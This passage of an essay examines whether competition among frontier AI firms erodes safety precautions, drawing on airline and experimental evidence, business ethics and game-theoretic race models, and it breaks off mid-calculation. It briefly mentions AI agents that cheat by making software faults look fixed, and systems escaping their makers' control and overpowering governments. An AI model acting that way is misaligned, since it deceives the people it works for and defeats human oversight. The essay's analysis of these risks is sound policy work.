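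Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because their experimental designs differed. They invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive condition and a control condition. They received 95 designs and ran 45, chosen essentially at random, with 18,123 online participants, about 400 per design. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). This effect is small: if behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the control condition about 52 percent of the time.

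The effect of competition varied widely between designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The teams had rated each other's designs before the experiments began, and in the better-rated half there was no clear evidence that competition did harm.

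These results are strong evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people in every setting, but weaker evidence against the claim that it reduces precaution in a particular industry. Participants did not risk losing a business by behaving well, as an honest inspection station might. Competition can also lower standards in a market without changing anyone's character, if careful firms close and careless ones survive. An experiment that measures how individuals behave on one occasion would not detect this. The 45 designs do show that the details of a contest matter at least as much as whether there is one, so evidence from proteins or exhaust tests cannot be assumed to apply to AI.

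### Why airlines became safer

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, kept American airlines from competing on price, so they competed on service. When the government ended these controls, many people feared that cheaper tickets would lead to worse maintenance and more crashes.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied the safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Passengers could see that some kinds of service had declined, and Rose describes the worry that things they could not see, such as safety, might have declined too. The accident data showed no increase in risk after 1978, and the accident rate fell by roughly 7 percent a year over the three decades.

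Rose did find a link between safety and money. Accidents are rare, with an average of 1.3 per airline per year in the sample, so ordinary statistical methods work badly. Rose used a model suited to counts of rare events, in which an airline's expected number of accidents is

D · exp(b₀ + b₁m + …),

where D is its number of departures in thousands and m is its operating margin in the previous year, meaning operating profit as a share of revenue. The dots stand for other influences, such as the average length of its flights, its experience and the year. The estimate of b₁ was −0.969. If the margin rises by 0.076 (7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in the sample), the exponent falls by about 0.074, so the airline can expect about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, this means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

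The estimate is imprecise and, on its own, just compatible with no effect. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so good management is unlikely to explain the link by producing both profits and safety. Rose also used the previous year's profits, which reduces the chance that the accidents had caused the losses. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. There was no clear link among the largest airlines.

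This supports only half of the argument that competition makes flying dangerous. Competition may reduce profits, and low profits seem to reduce safety at some airlines, but Rose did not measure competition. Rose also declined to draw a conclusion for or against deregulation, because that would have required estimating how deregulation had changed profits. An airline that puts off maintenance because it is short of cash is behaving differently from a well-funded firm that skips tests to stay ahead. A frontier AI firm could race even if it had plenty of money, or cut corners for lack of money without being in a race.

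The relationship between profits and safety may not be linear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports on a study by Madsen, who examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were least likely when an airline was doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that its performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, the chance of an accident fell by 7 percent. Managers may be more tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target than when they have already missed it. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gains most from cutting safety when the contest is close.

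Airlines have reasons to operate safely whatever their rivals do. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety record and can punish a bad one. A safer airline may be able to charge more for tickets, pay lower wages and get cheaper insurance. After an accident, an airline may have to replace the aircraft, pay damages and manage with fewer passengers, so it bears much of the harm from a crash it causes. Crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators attribute most of them to causes within the airline's control, such as crew error or poor maintenance.

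Airlines must also follow the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Deregulation freed them to compete on fares and routes but left these rules in place. If the rules require more precaution than an airline would choose for itself, the airline cannot respond to a price war by taking less precaution without breaking the law. Rose suggests that closer supervision by the FAA may be one reason why low profits had no clear effect on safety at the largest airlines. All the airlines in the sample were subject to safety regulation, liability and publicity while aircraft and air traffic control were improving. Their record therefore doesn't show how much each of these contributed to safety, or what an unregulated price war would have done.

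Airlines also get many warnings before a disaster. In the early and middle 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents (hazardous events that end without serious damage or injury) per million departures. That is nearly thirty warnings for every accident, and probably more, because some incidents go unreported. These warnings help only if people are willing to report them. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), anyone who works in the American aviation system can now report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts combine the reports and look for signs of trouble before anyone is hurt. A passenger's risk of dying on an American airline is now less than 1 in 98 million.

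The airlines and the inspection stations differ mainly in who is harmed by carelessness and who can see the harm, and less in how hard they compete. A crash publicly kills an airline's own customers. When an inspection station passes a car that should have failed, the customer is pleased, and no one can trace a child's asthma back to the test. AI products can have both kinds of fault. A coding assistant that deletes files is more like an unsafe airline, because it harms its own users and they can see the damage. A model that could help someone build a weapon is more like the car that should have failed, because the danger is mostly to other people.

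### How to tell whether AI firms have cut precautions

Only a few firms develop frontier AI, so nobody can compare thousands of them as Bennett and colleagues compared inspection stations. Outsiders have to judge from less systematic evidence, such as how long a firm tests its models, when it publishes its safety reports and what former employees say. Each is relevant to a different part of the claim that competition reduces safety.

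Suppose a firm tested one model for six months and its successor for two weeks. The shorter period shows that the firm is working faster, but the firm may reply that automated tests now do the same work in less time. The protein research gives some reason to take that reply seriously. Structural genomics groups took about seven months on average to go from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with about twenty months in ordinary laboratories, and their work was no worse. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but they saved time largely by leaving out work that didn't affect the structure's quality, as they usually deposited a structure without waiting to write a paper about it.

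The reply still needs checking, because automated tests can detect only dangers that someone has thought of. People who explore a model freely may find a problem that nobody expected, but they may need weeks. A firm that runs ten times as many automated tests but no longer gives its testers those weeks has added one precaution and lost another. A useful comparison between two models would therefore cover which dangers the firm looked for, how long skilled people had to search for others, and whether a bad result could still have delayed the release, since even thorough tests may prevent nothing if they finish after the launch date is settled.

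A late or missing safety report is weaker evidence of poor testing, because the firm may have done the tests and not written them up. But publishing test results is also a safety precaution. Aviation became safer partly because people in the industry could learn from each other's near misses, and a firm that keeps its results to itself gives its rivals no warning of the problems it found. Outsiders also cannot check the claim about automated testing if the firm does not say what it tested.

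Former employees can say more about the cause, because some were present when managers decided to move a launch forward. But they are not a random sample. People who thought their firm was careless are more likely to leave and speak about it, while those who stay may own shares whose value depends on the firm's reputation. Even a reliable statement that launches took priority over safety does not show that rivals were the reason, since a firm with no rivals might also hurry to earn revenue or please investors. Records showing that managers shortened safety tests after learning of a rival's launch date would be much stronger evidence.

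Safety scorecards for AI firms cannot settle whether competition reduces safety either. A single set of low grades could result from a race or from an industry that was always careless, so showing a decline requires several years of grades on the same scale. If firms with the same rivals get very different grades, competition cannot be the whole explanation, and the managers of the lower-graded firms should account for the difference.

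The studies of proteins and car inspections were persuasive because they included people who did the same work under less competitive pressure. For AI, the closest equivalent may be a comparison between models from the same firm. Researchers could compare the tests a firm runs when a rival is about to release a similar model with those it runs when it has a comfortable lead. They could also compare how it tests models for sale with how it tests equally capable models that it uses only internally. They would need to know what managers believed about their rivals at the time, since scientists seem to hurry when they fear a competitor, whether or not there is one.

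## Whether a safety-eroding race still promotes efficiency

A firm that releases an under-tested AI model may say that it is only competing, as bakers and airlines do. The market failures approach, which lets firms harm their rivals because competition makes markets efficient, leads to an argument against this defence:

1. Firms may harm their rivals because competition promotes efficiency.
2. Competition promotes efficiency only if firms bear or pay for the costs they cause.
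3. In a safety-eroding race, firms gain ground by cutting precaution at the expense of outsiders.
4. The permission to compete therefore does not cover gains made in this way.

The conclusion follows only if the permission extends no further than the reason for it, and permissions sometimes do extend further.

### Whole practices and single tactics

A defence lawyer may try to win an acquittal for a client she believes is guilty, although trials exist to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The usual justification is that trials go better overall if lawyers argue for their own side and leave the verdict to the court. A racing firm could defend itself similarly. It could say that markets work because firms concentrate on winning customers, and that a manager who asked whether each decision was good for society would do the job badly. On this view, the permission to compete this way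 comes from the value of business competition as a whole, so a firm keeps it even when one of its moves is inefficient.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) examines this kind of defence in law, politics and business. The boldest version is that everyone does better if all pursue their own narrow aims than if all try to consider everything, and people often claim this about competitive markets. A more modest version is that once some people are partisan, it is best if everyone is, though it might be better if nobody were. The weakest is only that the institution neutralises the damage partisans do. Defenders of any version have to explain how narrow aims lead to the good result and show that the necessary conditions hold. Applbaum asks, for example, how misleading advertising is supposed to make markets efficient.

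A firm that cuts its prices can defend the move on efficiency grounds, because buyers pay less and rivals have to match the offer. That defense only partly covers a firm that spends less time checking whether its model could help someone attack a hospital. Its customers get the model sooner, but nothing in the market makes the firm weigh their gain against the danger to the patients, who are not party to any sale. The comparison with lawyers also fails here, because in a trial an opposing lawyer contests each claim and a judge can stop an improper tactic, whereas nobody represents the patients when a firm sets its launch date.

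Applbaum also argues that "actions that are not wrong to allow might be wrong to do". A legislature may sensibly decline to ban all misleading political speech, because enforcing the ban would endanger honest debate, but a politician who misleads voters still wrongs them. Likewise, the people who design a market only allow a tactic, while a manager carries it out, so Applbaum holds the manager responsible if the tactic wrongs someone.

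He finds an argument from fair play more promising. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should accept their share of its burdens, so a firm that profits from competition has little reason to complain when a rival beats it by the same rules. This may well justify the harm one AI firm does to another by releasing first, but it is much harder to apply to the patients. They may benefit from AI, for instance through better drugs, but they never chose to compete and cannot decline the risk.

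Managers also cannot justify the risk by pointing to their duty to investors. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and poison their neighbours for their own gain. In Roland, people do the same things, but always as trustees for someone else, and they take pride in their loyalty. Their victims are no better off. He argues that a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, so investors cannot give managers a right they do not have themselves.

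Heath, in *Ethics for Capitalists*, likewise limits the strategies that competing firms may use. The lawyer's defence holds only in ordinary cases, where it supports a sensible division of labour. A manager need not work out the social effects of every price cut, because there is good reason to think price cuts generally help. There is no similar reason to trust a decision to skip safety tests.

### Costs that firms do not pay

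Efficiency requires firms to treat the harm they cause as a cost when they decide what to do, but not to avoid all harm or even to compensate their victims. A tax, the threat of a lawsuit or their managers' consciences can make them count this cost. Lawsuits do this well for moderate accidents but badly for disasters.

Suppose three months of testing would cost a firm $200 million in profit and reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, the tests would save the public $1 billion, so they are well worth running. But suppose the firm is worth only $10 billion. Even if a court held it liable for all the damage, it could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. The tests would then save the firm an average of only $100 million, which is less than they cost, so it does better by skipping them.

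The $200 million is also more than society loses by waiting. If customers buy from a rival during those three months, much of the firm's lost profit goes to the rival, and the customers lose only the difference between the two products. A racing firm therefore gives too little weight to the danger and too much to the losses from delay.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones writes that AI labs' actions clearly have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient". He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The inefficiency claim is a closing remark, not a result of his model, which has a single decision-maker and no competing firms. The bankruptcy example shows why the claim is still plausible.

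The argument applies only to what a firm gains by harming others without compensation, not to its permission to compete. If such harm cancelled that permission, no firm would have it, because every firm causes some. The baker's delivery van gives off exhaust, for example, but she may keep the customers she won with better bread, though not whatever she gained by polluting. Similarly, an AI firm can keep its right to sell a better model even if it had no right to the months it gained by endangering strangers.

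### Whether speed is worth the risk to outsiders

A safety-eroding race reduces precaution by definition, but this doesn't necessarily leave outsiders worse off. Some tests may produce nothing useful, and people can die because of delays. Someone dying of a disease that a better model would help cure has good reason to want a fast release, even if she never buys the model.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much danger such benefits could justify. In the simpler of his two models, society decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. Expected welfare is proportional to

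e^(−δT) · u(c),

where c is consumption after T years and u(c) is the value of living for a year at that level, with death counting as zero. Another year of AI adds g·c·u′(c) to that value but puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore continue until

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by standard estimates and yearly consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and extra spending matters less to them.

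If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, society should continue until this value reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion (γ) equal to 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57 percent rise in consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, it should not start in either case, because the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is then only 5. Jones says he made up these risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

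His second model has a single risk at adoption, after which growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. With γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit to only 7.1 percent, because there is a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a life. Medical progress is a much better argument for speed than wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent.

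Both models compare having AI with not having it. A racing firm usually chooses instead between releasing an AI system now and releasing a somewhat safer one later. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and his second model's formulas give an estimate of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. With γ = 2 and a 1 percent risk of extinction, if AI brings only wealth, a three-month wait by everyone is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 0.96 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, some people die during the wait whom AI would have saved, so testing would have to remove about a sixth of the risk, lowering it to about 0.84 percent.

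The answer changes if the initial danger is small. If an AI would halve the death rate but carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, delaying it by three months is not worthwhile, even if the delay removes the whole risk. This calculation leaves out disasters short of extinction, and few people expect one new model to halve the death rate overnight. Still, someone who thinks the risk is tiny and cures are close can consistently deny that a faster race harms outsiders on balance.

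Outsiders may also differ in how much risk they would accept. A person with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 4.9 percent for faster growth alone, but a person with γ = 3 would accept only 1.9 percent. Jones also expects poor people to accept more danger than rich people, because extra income does more for them. At a risk of 3 percent, a race would therefore be good for some people and bad for others. Its total benefits might still exceed its total harms, but Heath chose efficiency as his standard to avoid justifying one person's loss by another's gain. Applbaum warns that people who defend adversarial behaviour often confuse the claim that it does more good than harm with the claim that it leaves nobody worse off. He concedes that if morality only requires adding up benefits and burdens, there is no deep objection to an institution whose benefits match its burdens, but he thinks the people it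 harms are owed a reason they could reasonably accept.

The 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. The right amount of spending also depends on how well it works. On cautious assumptions, a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, the risk is 1 percent, and the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives

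0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

which means spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8 percent a year for ten years, even though it gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

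Nobody knows how much this spending would improve safety, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the danger was small or the spending hardly reduced it. In such cases, a firm that dropped the precaution would add almost no risk for outsiders. The third step of the argument therefore holds for precautions that work against a serious danger. For other precautions it has to be checked, and a firm that has just cut a test to beat a rival is poorly placed to do that.

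### Competing on safety

Firms might also gain an advantage by being more careful than their rivals. Anthropic, a frontier AI firm, calls this a "race to the top", in which one firm adopts a good safety practice and its rivals have to match it. Airlines show that competition and safety can go together, although an airline's own customers are at risk when something goes wrong.

Customers of AI firms want some kinds of safety out of self-interest. Suppose an independent tester published how often each firm's AI agents cheat on their tasks. A company that pays for an agent to fix its software loses money if the agent only makes the faults look fixed, so it would have good reason to check the figures before buying. Firms with bad scores would then have a commercial reason to improve.

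The hospital's patients need a different kind of safety. It requires models that refuse to help criminals break into computers, even though some of those criminals are customers. Honest customers may not care much about such safeguards either, and some will dislike them. A biologist whose harmless questions keep setting off a filter against biological weapons may move to a firm with a weaker filter, much as drivers in New York moved to garages that passed their cars. Competition then discourages precaution even if every customer is well informed.

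Strangers' safety can affect a firm's business. A bank may avoid a model that criminals could turn against its clients, an insurer may charge a reckless firm more, and talented engineers may refuse to work for one. A firm that shows a safeguard is cheap also makes it harder for rivals to claim they can't afford it. But these pressures work only if outsiders can see the precaution and someone with money or skill cares about it. A public ranking can even mislead customers. If they treat a low rate of cheating as a sign of general safety, a firm can improve its reputation by working on the faults they notice and neglecting the others.

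Selling a safer product is the kind of competition the permission is meant to encourage. A firm can therefore win honourably in a race to the top, but that does not excuse a firm that wins by neglecting dangers its customers never see.

### Leaving the limits to the law

A firm could accept all this and still argue that the legislature should decide which risks are acceptable. A law binds every rival at once, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. Managers have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should run. On this argument, the firm may skip any test that legislators have not required.

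The absence of a law doesn't mean that legislators considered the danger and accepted it, which weakens this argument. Heath points out that they may not have got round to passing one, or may have found a rule too costly to enforce. A firm that lobbied against a rule can hardly cite its absence as the public's considered judgement.

The reasons for regulating can help identify a firm's duties where no regulation exists. Governments limit what factories emit because the factories do not otherwise pay for the harm. If this is a good reason for a government to impose a limit, it is also a reason for a factory to limit its own emissions before the government acts. Thinking of ethics as self-regulation helps separate duty from generosity, which is difficult if a firm's only guide is to balance the interests of everyone it affects. A firm that pays for a new museum is being generous, because no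 market failure would justify forcing it to pay. But a regulator would have good reason to make an AI firm check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so on this view the check is a duty.

Some useful rules do not create such a duty. A government may want all firms to report their tests in the same format, but one firm cannot create a common format alone. A regulator would also leave some small market failures alone because correcting them would cost more than it saved, and a firm may do the same. The larger difficulty is that a self-regulating firm judges its own case, with its profits at stake. It can reduce this problem by publishing its tests and the reasons for its decisions, so that others can assess whether a competent regulator would have agreed.

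### Containing the rivalry

Dominic Martin's *The Contained-Rivalry Requirement and a 'Triple Feature' Program for Business Ethics* (2013) centres on the differences between what people in business owe to others in the market, inside their own firm and outside the market. Competition may be permissible in the market because markets produce their benefits when people pursue aims that cannot all succeed, at one another's expense. The hospital's patients are not the firm's competitors, and treating them as opponents produces no such benefit. Nor does treating a firm's own safety testers as opponents, as managers do if they regard every warning as an attempt to delay the launch.

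This supports the conclusion about outsiders without any calculation of the efficient amount of testing. The boundary between insiders and outsiders is not always clear, though, because the same person can be both a chatbot customer and a hospital patient. It makes more sense to ask what kind of dealing is involved than to sort people into groups. The terms the patient accepted when she subscribed to the chatbot have nothing to do with her exposure to an attack on the hospital.

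Waheed Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, objects to some kinds of rivalry even when they are fair and efficient. He imagines a physics department with two junior professors, each with a 50 percent chance of a permanent post. At first, each will get one if her own work is good enough. Then the department, although it could afford both posts, decides to give a single post to whoever does better. Their chances have not changed, but now each paper one of them publishes brings the other closer to losing her career, and each has a powerful reason to ignore the damage she is doing. Hussain thinks the department mistreats them by putting them in this situation, even if they stay good friends.

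He does not object to a casual game of tennis, because little depends on it and the players can leave. He objects to competition in institutions that control important goods and that people cannot easily escape. Even there, he accepts it if the stakes are moderate, as in markets where losers keep their health care but miss out on a bigger house. But he rules it out entirely when survival is at stake. A Roman emperor who locks two men in an arena and lets only one leave wrongs the survivor as well as the man who dies.

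AI firms are not in that position with one another. A firm that loses the race may close, but its engineers can find other work. The public has more at stake and cannot opt out, but Hussain's account does not quite fit its situation, because the account concerns people whose plans get in each other's way and the public is not competing with the firms. Part of his complaint still applies. A market that rewards speed regardless of the effect on strangers gives managers a powerful reason to disregard other people's lives, which is a fault in the market's rules even if some managers resist.

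Showing that the race is efficient would not answer this complaint. Hussain draws an analogy with a hiring scheme that keeps women or minorities out of positions of authority, which would be wrong even if it made everyone richer, including the people it excluded. But his theory covers institutions, not how people should act within them, so it gives legislators a reason to change the contest but no guidance to firms in the meantime. One of his remedies is to reduce the difference between winning and losing. Race models give another reason to do this, since firms gain less from haste when the prize depends less on speed. For example, rules that made it easier for customers to switch AI suppliers would make an early lead less valuable.

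### Wrong ways to race and wrong races

The four-step argument is an objection to gains that firms make by endangering outsiders. It does not show that a firm must stop building frontier AI, or even stop trying to be first. The firm may hire better engineers, buy faster chips or replace a slow test with a quick one that finds the same faults. But it must not shorten its search for serious dangers to outsiders because a rival has announced a launch date, or hide what it finds.

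Showing that the race as a whole is impermissible takes a further argument, such as that no firm can stay in it without cutting precautions that matter. That is plausible if adequate testing takes years and rivals do none, but much less plausible if testing takes a few weeks. A firm that cannot keep up by permissible means is like an athlete who can win only by doping, and it has no right to a place among the leaders.

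The technology may also be too dangerous to build yet, even if firms are careful. In Jones's second model, for instance, with γ = 2 and no medical benefits, AI is not worth building if its risk of extinction is above 4.9 percent. But this objection has little to do with competition, since a monopolist that built the same AI slowly would be just as wrong.

The hardest case is a firm that never skips a test but frightens its rivals into skipping theirs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team often makes the others less careful. The rivals' choices then endanger the public, and the rivals bear most of the blame. If a baker's success leads the shop across the street to put chalk in its flour, the baker has not poisoned anyone. She would still have some reason to care if she foresaw this, and more if the flour could kill people who had never bought bread from either shop. But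 efficiency gives no grounds for condemning her for taking the customers, because she won them with better bread.

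## The assurance problem among AI firms

Two firms can skip the same safety test for different reasons. One wants the lead and would skip the test whatever its rival did. The other would gladly run the test if it could count on its rival to do the same, but it can't. Their behaviour looks the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Good evidence that the rival was being careful would persuade the second firm to run the test, while the first would see a chance to get ahead.

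### Isolation and assurance

The economist Amartya Sen named these two predicaments in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), while studying how much a society should save. Suppose everyone would like the present generation to leave more to the next one, but each person would rather spend her own money and let the others save. Nobody saves and everybody is disappointed, which Sen called the isolation paradox. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, like the one that kept hockey players from wearing helmets. Sen's assurance problem changes one preference, so that a person who knows that everyone else will save would rather save too. She spends only if she expects somebody to drop out. Universal saving and universal spending are then each stable once people expect it.

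Sen's condition is strict, because a single defector is enough to make the others defect. Suppose an AI firm will be careful only if all four of its rivals are, and each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the firm could trust each rival individually and still have good reason to doubt that all of them will be careful.

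Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, used the distinction between isolation and assurance problems to explain why even fair-minded people need a state to collect taxes for public goods such as defence. In the isolation problem, the task is to find the binding agreement that would suit everyone best. In the assurance problem, people are willing to pay their share if others do, and the task is to convince them that the others are paying. Rawls thought that penalties help with this too, because if everyone believes the state will punish tax evaders, nobody has much reason to fear paying alone, and the state may never have to punish anyone.

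Game theorists often call the assurance game a stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post. If a hare runs past one of them, Rousseau writes, he will chase it without scruple and care little that his companions lose their prey. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) around this story, which he thought was a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so hunters who trust each other have no reason to leave. But a hunter who doubts the others may prefer the hare, because he can catch it without help and would go hungry waiting alone for the stag. Skyrms showed that cooperation can still spread under some conditions, such as when hunters deal mainly with their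 neighbours and copy the successful ones.

### A race between two firms

In a race between two firms, how much danger the firms themselves face can determine which of these games they are playing. In an invented example, two equally capable firms each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time, but if only one is fast, it wins 90 percent of the time. A careful winner does no harm, while a fast winner causes each firm an expected loss of x, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by that firm's loss if it happens.

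If both firms are careful, each can expect 50. If both are fast, each can expect 50 − x. If only one is fast, it can expect 90 − 0.9x and its careful rival 10 − 0.9x, because the fast firm wins, and endangers them both, nine times in ten. For three values of x, a firm's payoffs are:

| | x = 20 | x = 100 | x = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 72 | 0 | −360 |
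| Careful against a fast rival | −8 | −80 | −440 |
| Both fast | 30 | −50 | −450 |

A firm that expects a careful rival does better by being careful too if x is above about 44 (50 > 90 − 0.9x). A firm that expects a fast rival does better by being careful only if x is above 400 (10 − 0.9x > 50 − x). The second threshold is much higher because a fast rival will probably win and create the danger anyway, so caution achieves little.

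Below 44, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by being fast whatever the other does, although both would prefer a careful race. Between 44 and 400, they are in an assurance game, where each wants to match the other. Above 400, the danger is so great that each firm does best by being careful even if its rival is not.

At x = 100, a firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, the firm should be careful when

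50p − 80(1 − p) > 0·p − 50(1 − p).

This simplifies to 80p > 30, so p must be above 37.5 percent. The same steps for any x between 44 and 400 give a required probability of 50/x − 1/8. A firm therefore needs less confidence in its rival when a disaster would harm the firms more. It would have to be 87.5 percent sure of its rival at x = 50, but only 12.5 percent sure at x = 200.

Managers who think mainly about the worst case may race even when the odds favour being careful. At x = 100, the worst result is −50 for a fast firm and −80 for a careful one. The fast firm is still much worse off than Rousseau's hunter who settles for a hare, because its rival's haste endangers it too.

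The thresholds also depend on how much time the precautions take. If a lone fast firm won only 70 percent of the time, the firms would be in an assurance game for x between about 29 and 67, and at x = 100 both would be careful without needing to trust each other. Shortening a safety test from three months to a week could therefore do as much for cooperation as diplomacy.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use nearly the same model for two countries, but assume that the full danger arises as soon as either country accelerates, whoever wins. With the numbers above, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 40 instead of 44. The upper threshold would disappear, because one country's restraint does not reduce the danger once the other has accelerated.

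### Losses that the firms do not count

Nothing in these payoffs represents hospital patients or anyone else outside the two firms. Suppose a fast winner causes an expected loss of 20 to each firm and 1,000 to the public. Each firm still gains by being fast, exactly as it would if the public lost nothing. One of the firms wins the prize of 100 in any case, so in this example their haste adds nothing to the total and costs the public 1,000. (The example leaves out what customers might gain from an earlier release.)

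Firms' concern for strangers can change the game they face. If both firms gave a stranger's loss 3 percent of the weight they give their own, each would act as if x were 50 instead of 20, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. At 40 percent, each would act as if x were 420 and would be careful whatever its rival did. A law that made the firms pay for part of the public's losses would have the same effect, provided they could afford it.

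Trust between AI firms does not ensure that they protect outsiders. Two firms that trusted each other completely might agree to test for faults that would ruin them but not for dangers that fall almost entirely on strangers.

### Which game the firms are in

When a firm's managers call for everyone to slow down, they reveal little about whether the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Firms in either game prefer a careful race to a reckless one, so they have reason to ask for general restraint. A firm's behavior when it was confident that its rivals were being careful would reveal more, but firms in a close race seldom have that confidence.

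Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, leave the question open. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that firms maintain an acceptable level of precaution while they go on competing in other ways. Their condition for a firm to cooperate is the calculation above with letters in place of numbers:

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

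where a is the firm's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Five changes make cooperation more likely. The firm can become more confident in its rival (a higher p), gain more from mutual care (a higher a) or lose less by being careful alone (a higher b). It can also gain less by racing alone (a lower c) or expect a worse result from a mutual race (a lower d).

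These changes reinforce one another. A firm that sees its rival gaining more from care has more reason to trust it, and a firm that visibly trusts its rival is more likely to be trusted in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the two-firm example, drug companies have a higher x.

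In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) are much more confident that cooperation is possible, though they write about the United States and China. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. If that is true, rivals might go to war to stop the project, and a system that escaped its makers' control could overpower them as well. Even a controlled system could give the few people in charge enough power to end democracy at home. Both countries should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

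In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. They also show how a country that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers these two outcomes equally bad. It will then go ahead. If inspections lowered the 20 percent to 5, it would wait.

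The argument is weaker when applied to firms. Companies do not bomb each other's data centres, and a few months' lead in selling coding assistants would not let any of them rule the world. In this model, a country also counts its citizens' deaths as its own loss, whereas a firm may not. But a firm does share the danger of losing control, because a system that could overpower governments could also overpower the company that made it.

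Some people think the prize outweighs the shared danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, since a country only months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence worked because a country could build the weapons without using them and could strike back if attacked. In Ash's view, building a decisive AI amounts to using it, and the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

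*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes both of them and replies with a short calculation. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers a mutual pause when

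q > W/(W + D).

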